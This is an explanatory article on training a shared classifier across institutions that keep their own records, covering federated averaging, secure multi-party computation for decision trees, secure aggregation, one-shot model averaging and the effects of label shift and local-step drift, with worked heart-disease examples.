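# Training a shared classifier on records split across institutions: the privacy and learning problems

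## What does it mean to split training records across institutions?

Federated learning trains one model on records that several parties hold, while each party keeps its own records. For example, three hospitals might each examine patients with chest pain. Each hospital sees different patients but records the same information about them, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and later records whether they turned out to have heart disease. All three want a program that estimates the chance of heart disease in a new patient, but none has enough past cases to build a good one alone. Privacy law, caution or rivalry keeps them from pooling their records.

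If the institutions could combine their records, they would have a single table. The patients below are fictitious, but the columns come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), which has data from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach.

| Hospital | Patient | Age | Resting blood pressure (mm Hg) | Cholesterol (mg/dl) | Maximum heart rate | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
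| A | 1 | 63 | 145 | 233 | 150 | no |
| A | 2 | 58 | 130 | 286 | 112 | yes |
| B | 3 | 41 | 120 | 204 | 172 | no |
| B | 4 | 55 | 140 | 268 | 128 | yes |
| C | 5 | 67 | 160 | 254 | 108 | yes |
| C | 6 | 49 | 118 | 212 | 165 | no |

The last column is the label, the recorded correct answer that the program should learn to predict. In the real data, a positive label means that an X-ray of the arteries showed a major vessel narrowed by more than 50%.

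Splitting the table below patient 2 and again below patient 4, and giving each hospital one piece, produces a horizontal partition, in which every institution has the same columns for different records. A vertical partition splits the table by columns, so the parties hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank might have a customer's transactions while a credit agency has the customer's credit score. The parties then have to match their records person by person before they can train anything, and only one of them might have the labels.

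Records split by rows are easier to work with. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that each piece is a complete dataset with no columns missing, so each institution can train a model without consulting the others. This assumes that the columns mean the same thing everywhere, which is hard to verify when nobody can compare the pieces directly. *Federated Learning* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the loss of such cross-checks among the drawbacks of federated learning.

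Real partitions are also uneven. *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) assembled seven healthcare datasets for testing federated methods and divided each by a grouping already in the data, such as the hospital or the make of scanner. Its version of the heart-disease data has 13 input columns and is split across four hospitals, with 303, 261, 46 and 130 records.

### What the institutions want to compute

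A classifier is a formula that takes the inputs of a record and returns a class, or a probability for each class. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. Cyffers and colleagues use logistic regression for the heart-disease data. It multiplies each of the 13 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The 13 weights and the constant are its 14 parameters. A neural network is a longer formula of the same general kind, with thousands to many billions of parameters.

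Supervised training chooses a classifier's parameters by comparing its predictions with the labels. The loss measures how wrong the prediction for one record is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a patient with heart disease, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier put the chance of disease at 90%, and about 2.3 if it put the chance at 10%. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

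Write w for the parameters and ℓ_i(w) for the loss on record i. Suppose there are K institutions, institution k has n_k records, and the total is N. The average loss at institution k is

F_k(w) = (1/n_k) Σ ℓ_i(w), summing over the records i at institution k,

and the average loss over the whole table is

F(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(w) = Σ (n_k/N) F_k(w), where the first sum runs over all N records and the second over the K institutions.

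The second equality only regroups the terms, but it matters because it writes the objective for the whole table, the pooled objective, in terms of quantities that each institution can compute on its own premises. In the heart-disease data, the weights n_k/N are 41%, 35%, 6% and 18%.

The objective does not have to weight each hospital by its number of records. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) uses a plain average over the parties, which would raise the weight of the hospital with 46 records from 6% of the total to 25%. Equal weighting can be defended as fairer to the hospitals, but a single owner of all the records would ordinarily minimise a different objective.

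There are then three ways to train:

- **Local training:** each institution minimises its own F_k and ends up with its own model.
- **Pooled training:** someone gathers all the records in one place and minimises F there.
- **Federated training:** the institutions try to minimise F together without moving any records.

*Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines success by comparison with pooled training. If the federated model's accuracy differs from the pooled model's by less than a small number δ, the method has "δ-accuracy loss". *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2019) adds that a practical federated system should beat local training with the same type of model, since otherwise institutions have little reason to join. Neither condition is guaranteed. The gap to pooled training is also hard to measure in a live project, because the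 institutions cannot pool their records. Most of what researchers know about it comes from datasets like the heart-disease one, where somebody has already collected the records and can split them again.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). A server coordinates the training but holds no records. The paper had phones in mind, but with hospitals in their place, one round goes as follows.

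1. The server sends the current parameters w to every hospital. In the first round these are arbitrary starting values.
2. Each hospital copies w and trains the copy on its own records. It divides the records into small batches, computes the gradient on one batch, takes a step, moves to the next batch, and goes through all its records one or more times.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameters w_k back to the server, or equivalently the difference between w_k and w. This message is the update.
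4. The server replaces w with the weighted average Σ (n_k/N) w_k.

The rounds repeat until the model stops improving or the organisers end the training. Suppose the four heart-disease hospitals return values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 for one parameter. The new shared value is 0.31, below the unweighted average of 0.45, because the hospital that returned 0.9 has only 46 records.

The hospitals take many gradient steps in step 2 to reduce communication. They could instead send a gradient after every step, which is simpler to analyse but needs far more messages. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

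Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was poor when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins by sending out a common w. However, the 600-image sets were random samples from one collection, so the result does not show that averaging works for hospitals whose patients differ.

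For the logistic regression, each hospital therefore sends only fourteen numbers per round, plus the record count that the server needs for the weights. The rows of the table stay at the hospital, and so do the labels, because each hospital compares predictions with diagnoses on its own machines. But the update depends on both the rows and the labels, so if a hospital changed one patient's diagnosis and trained again, it would generally send slightly different numbers.

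Li and colleagues point out that one of the institutions can run the server instead of an outsider, and that if the institutions cannot agree on who should run it, they can exchange messages directly.

### Who could learn something they should not

An update never contains more information about the records than the records themselves do, and usually contains much less, but the basic method has no other built-in protection. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from Google and many universities, states that this method carries no formal guarantee of privacy. It sorts the risks by who can observe what.

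Whoever runs the server sees the most. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) notes that in plain FedAvg, the server receives each institution's update separately, round after round. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

Each institution normally receives only the shared model, but it gets a new version every round and knows its own contribution. If there are only two institutions, either one can use the record counts to subtract its own share from the average and recover the other's parameters exactly. With twenty institutions, each can recover only the combined contribution of the other nineteen.

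Users of the finished model cannot see the training messages. Some can only submit a record and see the prediction, while others have a copy of the parameters to examine. Avent and colleagues also mention that the engineers who build the model may see the results of several training runs with different settings.

CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from a UK government advisory centre, distinguishes "input privacy", which protects the updates during training, from "output privacy", which limits what the trained model reveals. Secure aggregation provides only input privacy. The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record makes much difference to the result.

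How much protection a project needs depends on how it expects these parties to behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may also tamper with the training. Yang and colleagues write that work on horizontal partitions usually assumes honest institutions and an honest-but-curious server. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) still makes this assumption, on the grounds that organisations subject to privacy regulation have little incentive to behave maliciously.

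That seems a fair reason not to expect sabotage from a hospital, but a weak reason to rule out curiosity. An institution can follow every step of the protocol and still study the models it receives without anyone else noticing. Banks that train a fraud detector together are also competitors. Avent and colleagues think that, among institutions, the other participants are likely to be the more important threat, and that outsiders may matter less because often only the participants get the final model.

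### A few institutions or millions of phones

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg for phones, and much of the later research kept that setting. Researchers call it "cross-device", and use "cross-silo" for collaborations between organisations. Avent and colleagues give the typical scale as 2 to 100 organisations for cross-silo training and up to ten billion devices for cross-device training.

Phones and hospitals also differ in how reliably they can take part in training. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the organisers expect 5% or more of the phones in any round to drop out. The server therefore works with a random selection of devices each round, typically between 50 and 5,000. A hospital is identifiable to the server and has a stable connection. It can take part in every round and keep intermediate results between rounds, which allows methods that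 would be impractical on phones.

McMahan and colleagues also assumed far more clients than records per client, whereas institutions are fewer and hold more records. The heart-disease data has four hospitals with an average of 185 records each, and hospitals with imaging archives hold many thousands. A phone owner could hardly train a useful model alone, but a large hospital often can, so the benefit of joint training has to be measured against local training.

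Privacy also means something different when institutions, rather than individuals, hold the records. The records on a phone mostly concern its owner, so hiding the phone's contribution largely hides that person. A hospital's update is computed from many patients' records, and each patient has a privacy interest separate from the hospital's interest in keeping its data to itself.

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who work on cross-institution projects, notes that the institutional setting has received less research attention than the phone setting. Cyffers and colleagues add that most experiments artificially divide a standard dataset among imaginary participants, which may miss differences between real hospitals, such as the tissue stains and scanners they use.

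### Learning problems and privacy problems

Splitting the records causes both learning problems and privacy problems, and solving one kind does not solve the other. Learning problems arise because the institutions' patients and labelling habits differ, so they may not be able to train a model as good as the pooled one, or even one that suits them all. Privacy problems arise because the updates and the finished model may disclose information about the people in the records. If the three hospitals drew their patients at random from one city and diagnosed them by the same rule, averaging would work well, but whoever runs the server could still inspect the updates for patient information. Perfect cryptography could hide every update, but the shared model would still have to serve hospitals with different patients and labelling habits. Addressing one problem can also worsen the other, since noise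 that protects patients makes the model less accurate.

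## When can split records be used as if they were pooled?

A horizontal partition does not reduce accuracy if the training method needs only sums over the records. Each institution adds up its own records, and someone adds the institutions' totals to get the same result as a single owner of the whole table would. Several standard classifiers work this way.

### Classifiers that need only sums

A decision tree classifies a patient by checking one input at a time until it reaches a class. To choose which input to check first, the algorithm that builds the tree needs only counts. Suppose two hospitals have given their patients the same test.

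| | Positive, ill | Positive, well | Negative, ill | Negative, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Sum | 35 | 25 | 15 | 125 |

The tree-building algorithm ID3 scores each input by its information gain, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the proportion of patients in each class and the sum is over the classes. With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits if all patients have the same label and 1 bit if half of them are ill.

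Of the 200 patients, 50 are ill, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Among the 60 who tested positive, 35 are ill (0.980 bits), and among the 140 who tested negative, 15 are ill (0.491 bits). The average entropy after the test is (60/200) × 0.980 + (140/200) × 0.491 = 0.638 bits, so the information gain is 0.811 − 0.638, or about 0.17 bits.

A pooled table would contain the same four sums and give the same gain, even though the test is far more informative at hospital A (0.256 bits) than at hospital B (0.037 bits). The hospitals have to add their counts before computing the gain, because entropy is not a linear function of the counts. Averaging their separate gains would give 0.147 bits instead. Once they have chosen an input, each hospital sorts its own records by that input, and they count again within each branch.

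Naive Bayes, another simple classifier, uses the same counts. It needs the frequency of each class (here 25% of patients are ill) and the frequency of each input value within a class (70% of the ill and 17% of the well tested positive). It multiplies these frequencies together, treating the inputs as independent within each class. For a numerical input such as cholesterol, a common version fits a bell curve to each class, which requires only a count, a sum and a sum of squares.

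Linear regression predicts a number rather than a class, but it shows how far sums can go. Write X_k for the table of inputs at hospital k and y_k for its column of outcomes. The pooled solution is

θ = (Σ X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹ (Σ X_kᵀy_k), summing over the hospitals,

so, as *Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* points out, one message from each site is enough to reproduce it.

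Logistic regression has no such formula, but every step of its training uses sums. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the pooled objective from the previous section gives

∇F(w) = Σ (n_k/N) ∇F_k(w).

If every hospital computes its full gradient at the same w, and the server takes one step along the weighted average of those gradients, the step is identical to the one computed on pooled records. The same holds for neural networks, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from this identity. FedAvg no longer matches the pooled step once a hospital takes a second local step, because that hospital then computes its gradient at parameter values the other hospitals do not share.

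Matching pooled training exactly takes one round of messages per step. Newton's method needs far fewer steps because it also uses the second derivatives of the loss, which are also sums over records. A system called GLORE applies it to logistic regression. In the hospital consortium described in *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations*, where the model had p inputs, each institution sent a vector of p + 1 numbers and a (p + 1)-by-(p + 1) matrix in every round. For the heart-disease data, that would be 14 numbers and a 14-by-14 matrix. The review *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* describes GLORE as one of the earliest methods to match pooled logistic regression exactly.

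Newer methods need only one round of exchange. Wu, Reps and colleagues (2025) achieved this without loss in *COLA-GLM* for a family of regressions that includes logistic regression, and applied the method to an international influenza cohort and a US study of COVID-19 deaths. *Unlocking efficiency in real-world collaborative studies* (2025) extended the approach to models with site-specific effects. In simulations with various rules for withholding small counts, its estimates differed from the pooled ones by at most 3%.

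A method that matches the pooled coefficients may still misstate their uncertainty. *Distributed Statistical Analyses* (2024), a review of 41 articles, found six approaches to this kind of regression, all of which assumed that the sites had the same number of records and similar patients. The review notes that differences in patients between sites may distort the confidence intervals even when they don't affect the coefficients, so it derives corrected intervals.

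Sums can also reveal individual records. If a hospital has only one patient and the regression includes a constant, the first row of X_kᵀX_k is that patient's record. *Secure and Efficient Regression Analysis Using a Hybrid Cryptographic Framework* warns that GLORE's unencrypted messages may compromise privacy when an institution has few records, and *Privacy-preserving logistic regression with secret sharing* raises a similar concern about its matrices. Decision trees have the same problem because the counts shrink with every branch, and a count of one describes one person.

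### Building a tree without showing the counts

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while learning only the result. In the 1980s, cryptographers found methods that work for any function. The parties write the function as a circuit of logic gates and run a short protocol for each gate. The circuit grows with the input, so these methods were impractical for whole databases.

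*Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2000) made it practical for two parties to run ID3 on the union of their records. Each party does most of the work alone by counting its own records, and only the counts go through the cryptographic protocol.

They begin by rewriting the entropy that remains after checking an input. Let T(a) be the records with value a for that input, and T(a,c) those that also belong to class c. Multiplying the remaining entropy by the number of records, and switching to natural logarithms, gives

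Σ |T(a)| ln |T(a)| − Σ |T(a,c)| ln |T(a,c)|,

where the first sum runs over the values and the second over all pairs of value and class. For the test above, this is

60 ln 60 + 140 ln 140 − 35 ln 35 − 25 ln 25 − 15 ln 15 − 125 ln 125 ≈ 88.4.

The best input is the one with the smallest total. Every term has the form (v₁+v₂) ln (v₁+v₂), where v₁ is hospital A's count and v₂ is hospital B's. For example, the 35 is 30 + 5. The protocol works as follows.

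1. Each hospital counts its own records for every input, value and class.
2. For each term, the hospitals run a small protocol that gives each of them a random share of (v₁+v₂) ln (v₁+v₂). The shares add up to the term in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. If the limit were 1,000, then 35 ln 35, which is about 124, might become 731 for A and 393 for B, since 731 + 393 = 1,124. Each share by itself is equally likely to be any number, so it carries no information about the counts.
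3. Each hospital adds and subtracts its own shares to get a share of the total for each input.
4. The hospitals enter these shares into a small circuit that reveals only which input has the smallest total. Both will see this in the finished tree anyway.
5. Each hospital divides its own records by the chosen input, and the process repeats in every branch.

Step 2 is the hard one because logarithms are awkward to compute in secret. A small circuit first writes x = v₁+v₂ as 2ⁿ(1+ε), with ε between −½ and ½, and gives the hospitals random shares of ε and of n ln 2. The hospitals approximate the remaining term, ln(1+ε), with the first few terms of the series ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3 − … . Hospital A turns these terms into a polynomial using its own share of ε and a random offset. Hospital B then obtains the polynomial's value at its own share, without learning the polynomial or revealing the share to A.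 Two similar exchanges multiply ln x by x.

Cutting the series short introduces a small error, so when two inputs have nearly equal gains, the protocol may choose a different one than exact ID3 would. The two trees should still predict about equally well. Thirteen terms are enough to rank correctly any two inputs whose gains differ by more than 0.0001 bits.

Lindell and Pinkas define security by simulation. Let x and y be the two parties' inputs, f₁(x,y) and f₂(x,y) their outputs, and view₁ everything that the first party sees during the protocol. The protocol is private towards the first party if some efficient algorithm S₁ makes the pair

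(S₁(x, f₁(x,y)), f₂(x,y))

computationally indistinguishable from the pair (view₁(x,y), output₂(x,y)), and the same must hold for the second party. In other words, the first hospital could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange from its own records and the finished tree, so the exchange taught it nothing more. For ID3 the imitation is easy to write. The shares are random numbers, and the finished tree determines the circuits' answers.

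The definition is strict enough that running two tests in the wrong order can violate it. A branch ends when there are no inputs left to check, in which case the leaf gets the majority class, or when all its records belong to one class. Lindell and Pinkas test for remaining inputs first. If the class test came first, a hospital whose patients were all ill in a branch with no inputs left would learn whether the other hospital's were all ill too. The finished tree would show only that most of the combined group was ill.

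The traffic for each node of the tree grows with the logarithm of the number of records, because a count of up to N takes about log₂ N binary digits to write. For a million records, with 15 inputs of 10 values each and four classes, Lindell and Pinkas estimate this traffic at 9.6 million bits times a small constant. Sending it took seconds on a fast network of the time, and the computing took minutes. Doubling the number of records raises log₂ N from 20 to 21, which adds about 5% to the traffic.

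### More institutions and other classifiers

*Privacy Preserving ID3 over Horizontally, Vertically and Grid Partitioned Data* (Kuijpers, Lemmens and colleagues, 2008) uses a simple secure-sum protocol to run ID3 with more than two parties. The first party adds a random number to its count and passes the total to the second, which adds its own count and passes it on. When the total comes back, the first party subtracts the random number and announces the sum. No other party can interpret the running total, but a party's two neighbours can expose its count by comparing what one sent with what the other received. To make this harder, each party can split its count into several parts and pass each part around the parties in a different order, so that more of them would have to collude.

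Zhan, Matwin and Chang (2005), in *Privacy-Preserving Decision Tree Classification Over Horizontally Partitioned Data*, add the counts under homomorphic encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. One party holds the decryption key, and the others take turns multiplying their encrypted counts into the total. This method is also vulnerable to collusion, because if the second party forwards what it received to the key holder, the key holder can work out the first party's count.

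Naive Bayes is simpler to protect than ID3 because it needs only a secure sum for each count. Kantarcioglu's *Privacy-preserving distributed data mining and processing on horizontally partitioned data* developed further cryptographic methods for this kind of partition and studied how to use the resulting models privately. For logistic regression, *Secure Multi-pArty Computation Grid LOgistic REgression (SMAC-GLORE)* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) hid the intermediate results that GLORE exchanges openly.

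Support vector machines are harder to train on split records. They look for the boundary that best separates two classes, and the usual way to get a curved boundary is to compute a kernel matrix, a table of similarities between every pair of records. Many pairs contain records from two different institutions, so no institution alone can compute all the similarities involving its records.

In *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Horizontally Partitioned Data via Random Kernels*, Mangasarian and Wild compare the records with random points instead of with each other. The institutions agree on a random matrix B with fewer rows than each record has inputs. Institution i, with records A_i, publishes its labels and the product A_iB′, where B′ is the transpose of B. Anyone can stack these products and train a classifier on them. For a curved boundary, each institution publishes its records' similarities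 to the rows of B in place of the product.

Mangasarian and Wild tested this on seven public datasets, randomly dividing the records so that each institution had about 25. With a straight boundary, sharing reduced errors on six of the seven datasets, compared with the average institution working alone. On the Cleveland heart-disease records, the error rate fell from 23.5% to 16.5%. With curved boundaries, sharing reduced errors on all seven. Accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary support vector machine trained on the pooled records. A hospital with hundreds of patients would gain less from sharing than one with 25.

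The privacy argument is weaker than the accuracy results. Mangasarian and Wild show that infinitely many record tables are consistent with each published product, so nobody can work out the true one from the product alone. But B had 12 rows for the Cleveland data, which has 13 inputs, so the straight-boundary version publishes 12 equations in 13 unknowns for every patient. Someone who knows a patient's age and can pick out the right row could usually solve for the other 12 values. The labels are also public from the start. Lindell and Pinkas's definition would rule out both disclosures.

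### Secure aggregation

The only secure operation federated training needs is adding up the institutions' updates in each round. Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation for this purpose. Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. In this example with one parameter, all arithmetic is modulo 100, so 108 becomes 8 and −101 becomes 99.

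| Hospital | Private value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +61 (with B), +35 (with C) | 8 |
| B | 25 | −61 (with A), +73 (with C) | 37 |
| C | 7 | −35 (with A), −73 (with B) | 99 |

The server adds 8, 37 and 99, gets 144 and keeps the last two digits, 44, which is 12 + 25 + 7. The masks have cancelled, and the three numbers the server received look random apart from their sum. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its record count before masking it, and the server also collects the sum of the counts. The protocol works on whole numbers, so the hospitals must round their updates, which introduces a small error.

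Each mask is as long as the update. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of participants agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into a mask with the same pseudorandom generator.

If hospital C goes offline before sending its value, the server gets 8 + 37 = 45 instead of A and B's true sum, 37, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. At the start, each participant splits its secrets into pieces and distributes them, so that any t participants can reconstruct a secret but fewer than t learn nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send the server their pieces, and the server reconstructs C's masks and removes them from the total.

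Reconstructing C's masks is risky because C may only have been slow. If its 99 arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks 35 and 73, the server can add them back and find C's private value, 7. Each participant therefore adds a second mask that it shares with nobody and also splits into pieces. The server can request the pieces that remove a participant's pairwise masks if that participant is missing, or its second mask if it is present. Honest participants never release both kinds of pieces for the same participant.

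The protection weakens as more institutions collude with the server. If A shows the server its masks, B and C are still protected by the mask of 73 that only they know. The server learns that their values add up to 32, which it could also have found by subtracting A's 12 from the total. If A and B both help the server, it can subtract their values from the total to get C's, and no protocol that reveals the sum can prevent this.

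The number t has to allow for both problems. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that t must exceed n/2 when the server acts alone, and recommends more than 2n/3 when participants may collude with it. Four hospitals would set t to 3. They could then tolerate one dropout and one hospital colluding with the server, and any sum the server learned would still combine the values of at least two other hospitals. If the server may also break the rules, for instance by giving participants conflicting lists of who has dropped out, the protocol needs digital signatures and an extra round of checks.

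Dropouts account for much of the server's computing time. With 500 participants and updates of 100,000 numbers, the server in the 2017 tests needed 2 seconds when everyone finished, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. Four hospitals with reliable connections would hardly notice the delay. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* later reduced the load on each participant in very large groups, which matters more for phones than for hospitals. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) studies protection that would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. To withstand T colluding participants, its scheme has each participant generate T + 1 random numbers for every number in its update.

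### What the cryptography does not promise

None of these guarantees limits what the agreed result itself reveals, which may be a great deal. A simulation proof shows only that the messages reveal nothing beyond that result. As with plain averaging, if only two hospitals compute a secure sum, each can find the other's counts by subtracting its own from the total. A finished tree may have a leaf that describes a single patient, and larger models can also leak information about their training records.

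The cryptography also cannot check that the inputs are true. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of a party that enters an empty database, follows the protocol and receives a tree built from the other party's records alone. The honest-but-curious assumption excludes such behaviour, but no protocol can prevent it, so they conclude that the parties need some trust in each other anyway.

False inputs can also damage the model. Bonawitz and colleagues' secure aggregation protocol does not check the updates, so a participant could, for example, double its values. The server may detect an absurd total but probably not a small distortion, and the masks keep it from inspecting individual updates. Participants could prove cryptographically that their values lie in an agreed range, but in 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues expected a single such proof to require more resources than the entire protocol. A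 valid proof would still not show that the values came from real patients.

### Averaging finished models once

To reduce communication, each institution can train its own model to completion and send the parameters once for the server to average. The averaged model can come close to the one trained on pooled records, but it is generally not the same, because the parameters that minimise a loss are not a sum over records.

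*On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning* (2014) explains why averaging the institutions' models can give nearly the same error as training on the pooled table. When an institution has many records, the error in its parameters is roughly a fixed matrix times the average of its records' gradients, all taken at the ideal parameters. Averaging the models therefore averages these gradients over all the records, which gives roughly the error of pooled training. The remaining difference shrinks faster than the error itself as the number of records grows.

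Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, measured the gap for N records divided among m machines. The expected squared distance between the averaged parameters and the ideal ones for the whole population is of order

1/N + (m/N)².

The 1/N term is random error that a pooled model would also have. The (m/N)² term comes from bias. Models trained on N/m records tend to err in the same direction, by an amount of order m/N, so averaging them does not remove this error. The bias term is smaller than the 1/N term as long as m is below √N. With a million records, the guarantee therefore matches the best possible rate for pooled training up to about a thousand machines.

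The result has several conditions:

- All the records are independent draws from one population, and each machine gets an equal, random share.
- The loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, and it curves upwards at the ideal parameters. This excludes most neural networks, including the digit-reading networks in the previous section that averaged well only from a common start.
- The curvature of the loss changes smoothly, and the gradients do not vary too wildly between records.

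Zhang and colleagues consider the last two conditions mild for linear and logistic regression, but they show that averaging can fail without smooth curvature. In their counterexample, the average loss curves twice as sharply to the left of the ideal value as to the right. Random variation in the data therefore pushes the estimates about twice as far to the right as to the left, so their average is too high. The squared error stays of order m/N, so it does not vanish as more machines are added with the same number of records each.

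They also found a way to remove most of the ordinary bias in the same single round. Each machine trains a second model on a random fraction r of its records, and this model has about 1/r times the bias of the first. If θ₁ is the average of the full models and θ₂ the average of the smaller ones, the combination (θ₁ − rθ₂)/(1 − r) cancels the bias to first order and reduces the second error term to (m/N)³. This correction clearly improved on plain averaging when tested on about 240 million records of advertisement clicks from a Chinese search engine.

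The four heart-disease hospitals have 740 records, so 1/N is about 46 times as large as (m/N)². That ratio doesn't establish that averaging is safe here, because the formula leaves out constants that depend on the data. With only 46 patients to fit 14 parameters, the smallest hospital's logistic regression may separate the ill from the well perfectly. Its weights would then keep growing for as long as training continues and could dominate the average. The hospitals also hold unequal shares of the records and draw their patients from different populations. When populations differ, the average of the local models can differ from the pooled model even if every hospital has unlimited records.

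## What goes wrong when the institutions serve different populations?

Differences between the institutions' populations can cause two problems. A single model may fit none of the populations well, even if it is trained on the pooled records. FedAvg may also fail to reach the model that pooled training would produce, because each institution's local training moves the parameters in a different direction between averaging steps.

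### How the records can differ

Label shift means that some classes are more common at one institution than at another, while each class looks the same everywhere. In *MORPHFED*, Ansah, Ruffell and colleagues (2026) trained white blood cell classifiers on microscope images from two centres, JHH and MUH. Segmented neutrophils, normally the most common white cells in blood, make up 9.0% of the images at JHH and 56.7% at MUH. Part of this difference arises because JHH's total includes thousands of images outside the 11 cell types that the centres have in common. Among those 11 types, segmented neutrophils make up 20.6% of JHH's images, still little more than a third of MUH's share.

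Covariate shift means that the inputs differ between institutions, but the same input would get the same label at each. The two centres' slides also differ in staining, so the same type of cell has different colours at each, though an expert would still give it the same label. Covariate shift would do no harm if a model could learn the true relation between input and label exactly, but real models are often too simple to do so. Suppose the risk of heart disease rises slowly until age 60 and steeply afterwards. A logistic regression with a single weight for age will learn a shallow slope at a hospital with young patients, a steep slope at one with old patients, and a slope in between on the pooled records.

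Institutions can also hold unequal numbers of records, as the heart-disease hospitals do. If the hospitals all drew patients from the same population, a small hospital's own model would be less precise but not systematically different. Concept shift, where institutions give the same input different labels, is a separate problem.

### What label shift does to a prediction

Suppose a test finding is ten times as common among people with a disease as among people without it. Its likelihood ratio is then 10, so by Bayes' rule the finding multiplies the odds of disease by 10. Hospital A is a general clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, and hospital B is a specialist centre where 20% do.

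| | Prevalence | Odds before the finding | Odds after | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 2% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Hospital B | 20% | 0.250 | 2.50 | 71% |
| Equal pool of both | 11% | 0.124 | 1.24 | 55% |

A model trained on the pool gives every patient with the finding a 55% chance of disease. That is correct for a patient drawn at random from the pool but wrong at both hospitals. If doctors treated every patient the model put above 50%, about five in six of hospital A's patients with the finding would be treated for a disease they don't have.

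Prior correction repairs the prediction by replacing the pool's prevalence with the local one. If π is the prevalence in the pool and π_k the prevalence at hospital k, then

local odds = pooled odds × [π_k/(1 − π_k)] / [π/(1 − π)].

For hospital A, this lowers the odds from 1.24 to 0.20 and brings the chance back to 17%. In a logistic regression, the correction changes only the constant, by −1.80 at hospital A and +0.70 at hospital B.

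The correction needs the local prevalence, which a patient's record does not contain. A hospital can estimate it by counting cases in its labelled records, but a small hospital gets only a rough estimate, and one that joins after training may have no labels to count. If hospital A took its prevalence to be 5% instead of 2%, it would put the chance of disease given the finding at 34%, twice the true figure. The correction also assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same everywhere, which would be false if, for example, hospital A saw patients at an earlier stage of the disease, when the finding is less common.

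ROC-AUC, a common measure of accuracy, does not reveal this problem. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. With two classes, prior correction moves all of a hospital's predictions up or down without changing their order. The ROC-AUC within each hospital is therefore the same before and after correction, even though the uncorrected probabilities may be badly wrong.

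### Why federated averaging drifts

The second problem arises during training. It already appears with two hospitals and one parameter w. Suppose their average losses are

F_A(w) = ½w² and F_B(w) = ½·9(w − 1)².

Hospital A's loss is lowest at w = 0 and hospital B's at w = 1, and B's loss curves nine times as sharply. With equal weights, the gradient of the pooled loss is ½[w + 9(w − 1)], which is zero at w = 0.90. The pooled optimum is close to B's best value because the same error in w raises B's loss much more than A's.

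With a step size of 0.1, each local step at A multiplies w by 0.9, and each local step at B multiplies the distance from 1 by 0.1. After E local steps from a shared w, the hospitals send back

w_A = 0.9^E w and w_B = 1 + 0.1^E (w − 1).

FedAvg stops moving when the average of these two equals the w they started from. Solving for w gives

w = (1 − 0.1^E) / [(1 − 0.1^E) + (1 − 0.9^E)].

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Pooled loss there |
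|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With one local step, B's steeper loss produces a larger move, so B has the right amount of influence. By the fifth step, B has nearly reached 1, while A is still moving towards 0. With no limit on the steps, each hospital reaches its own best value and FedAvg takes the midpoint, regardless of how steeply each hospital's loss rises away from that value.

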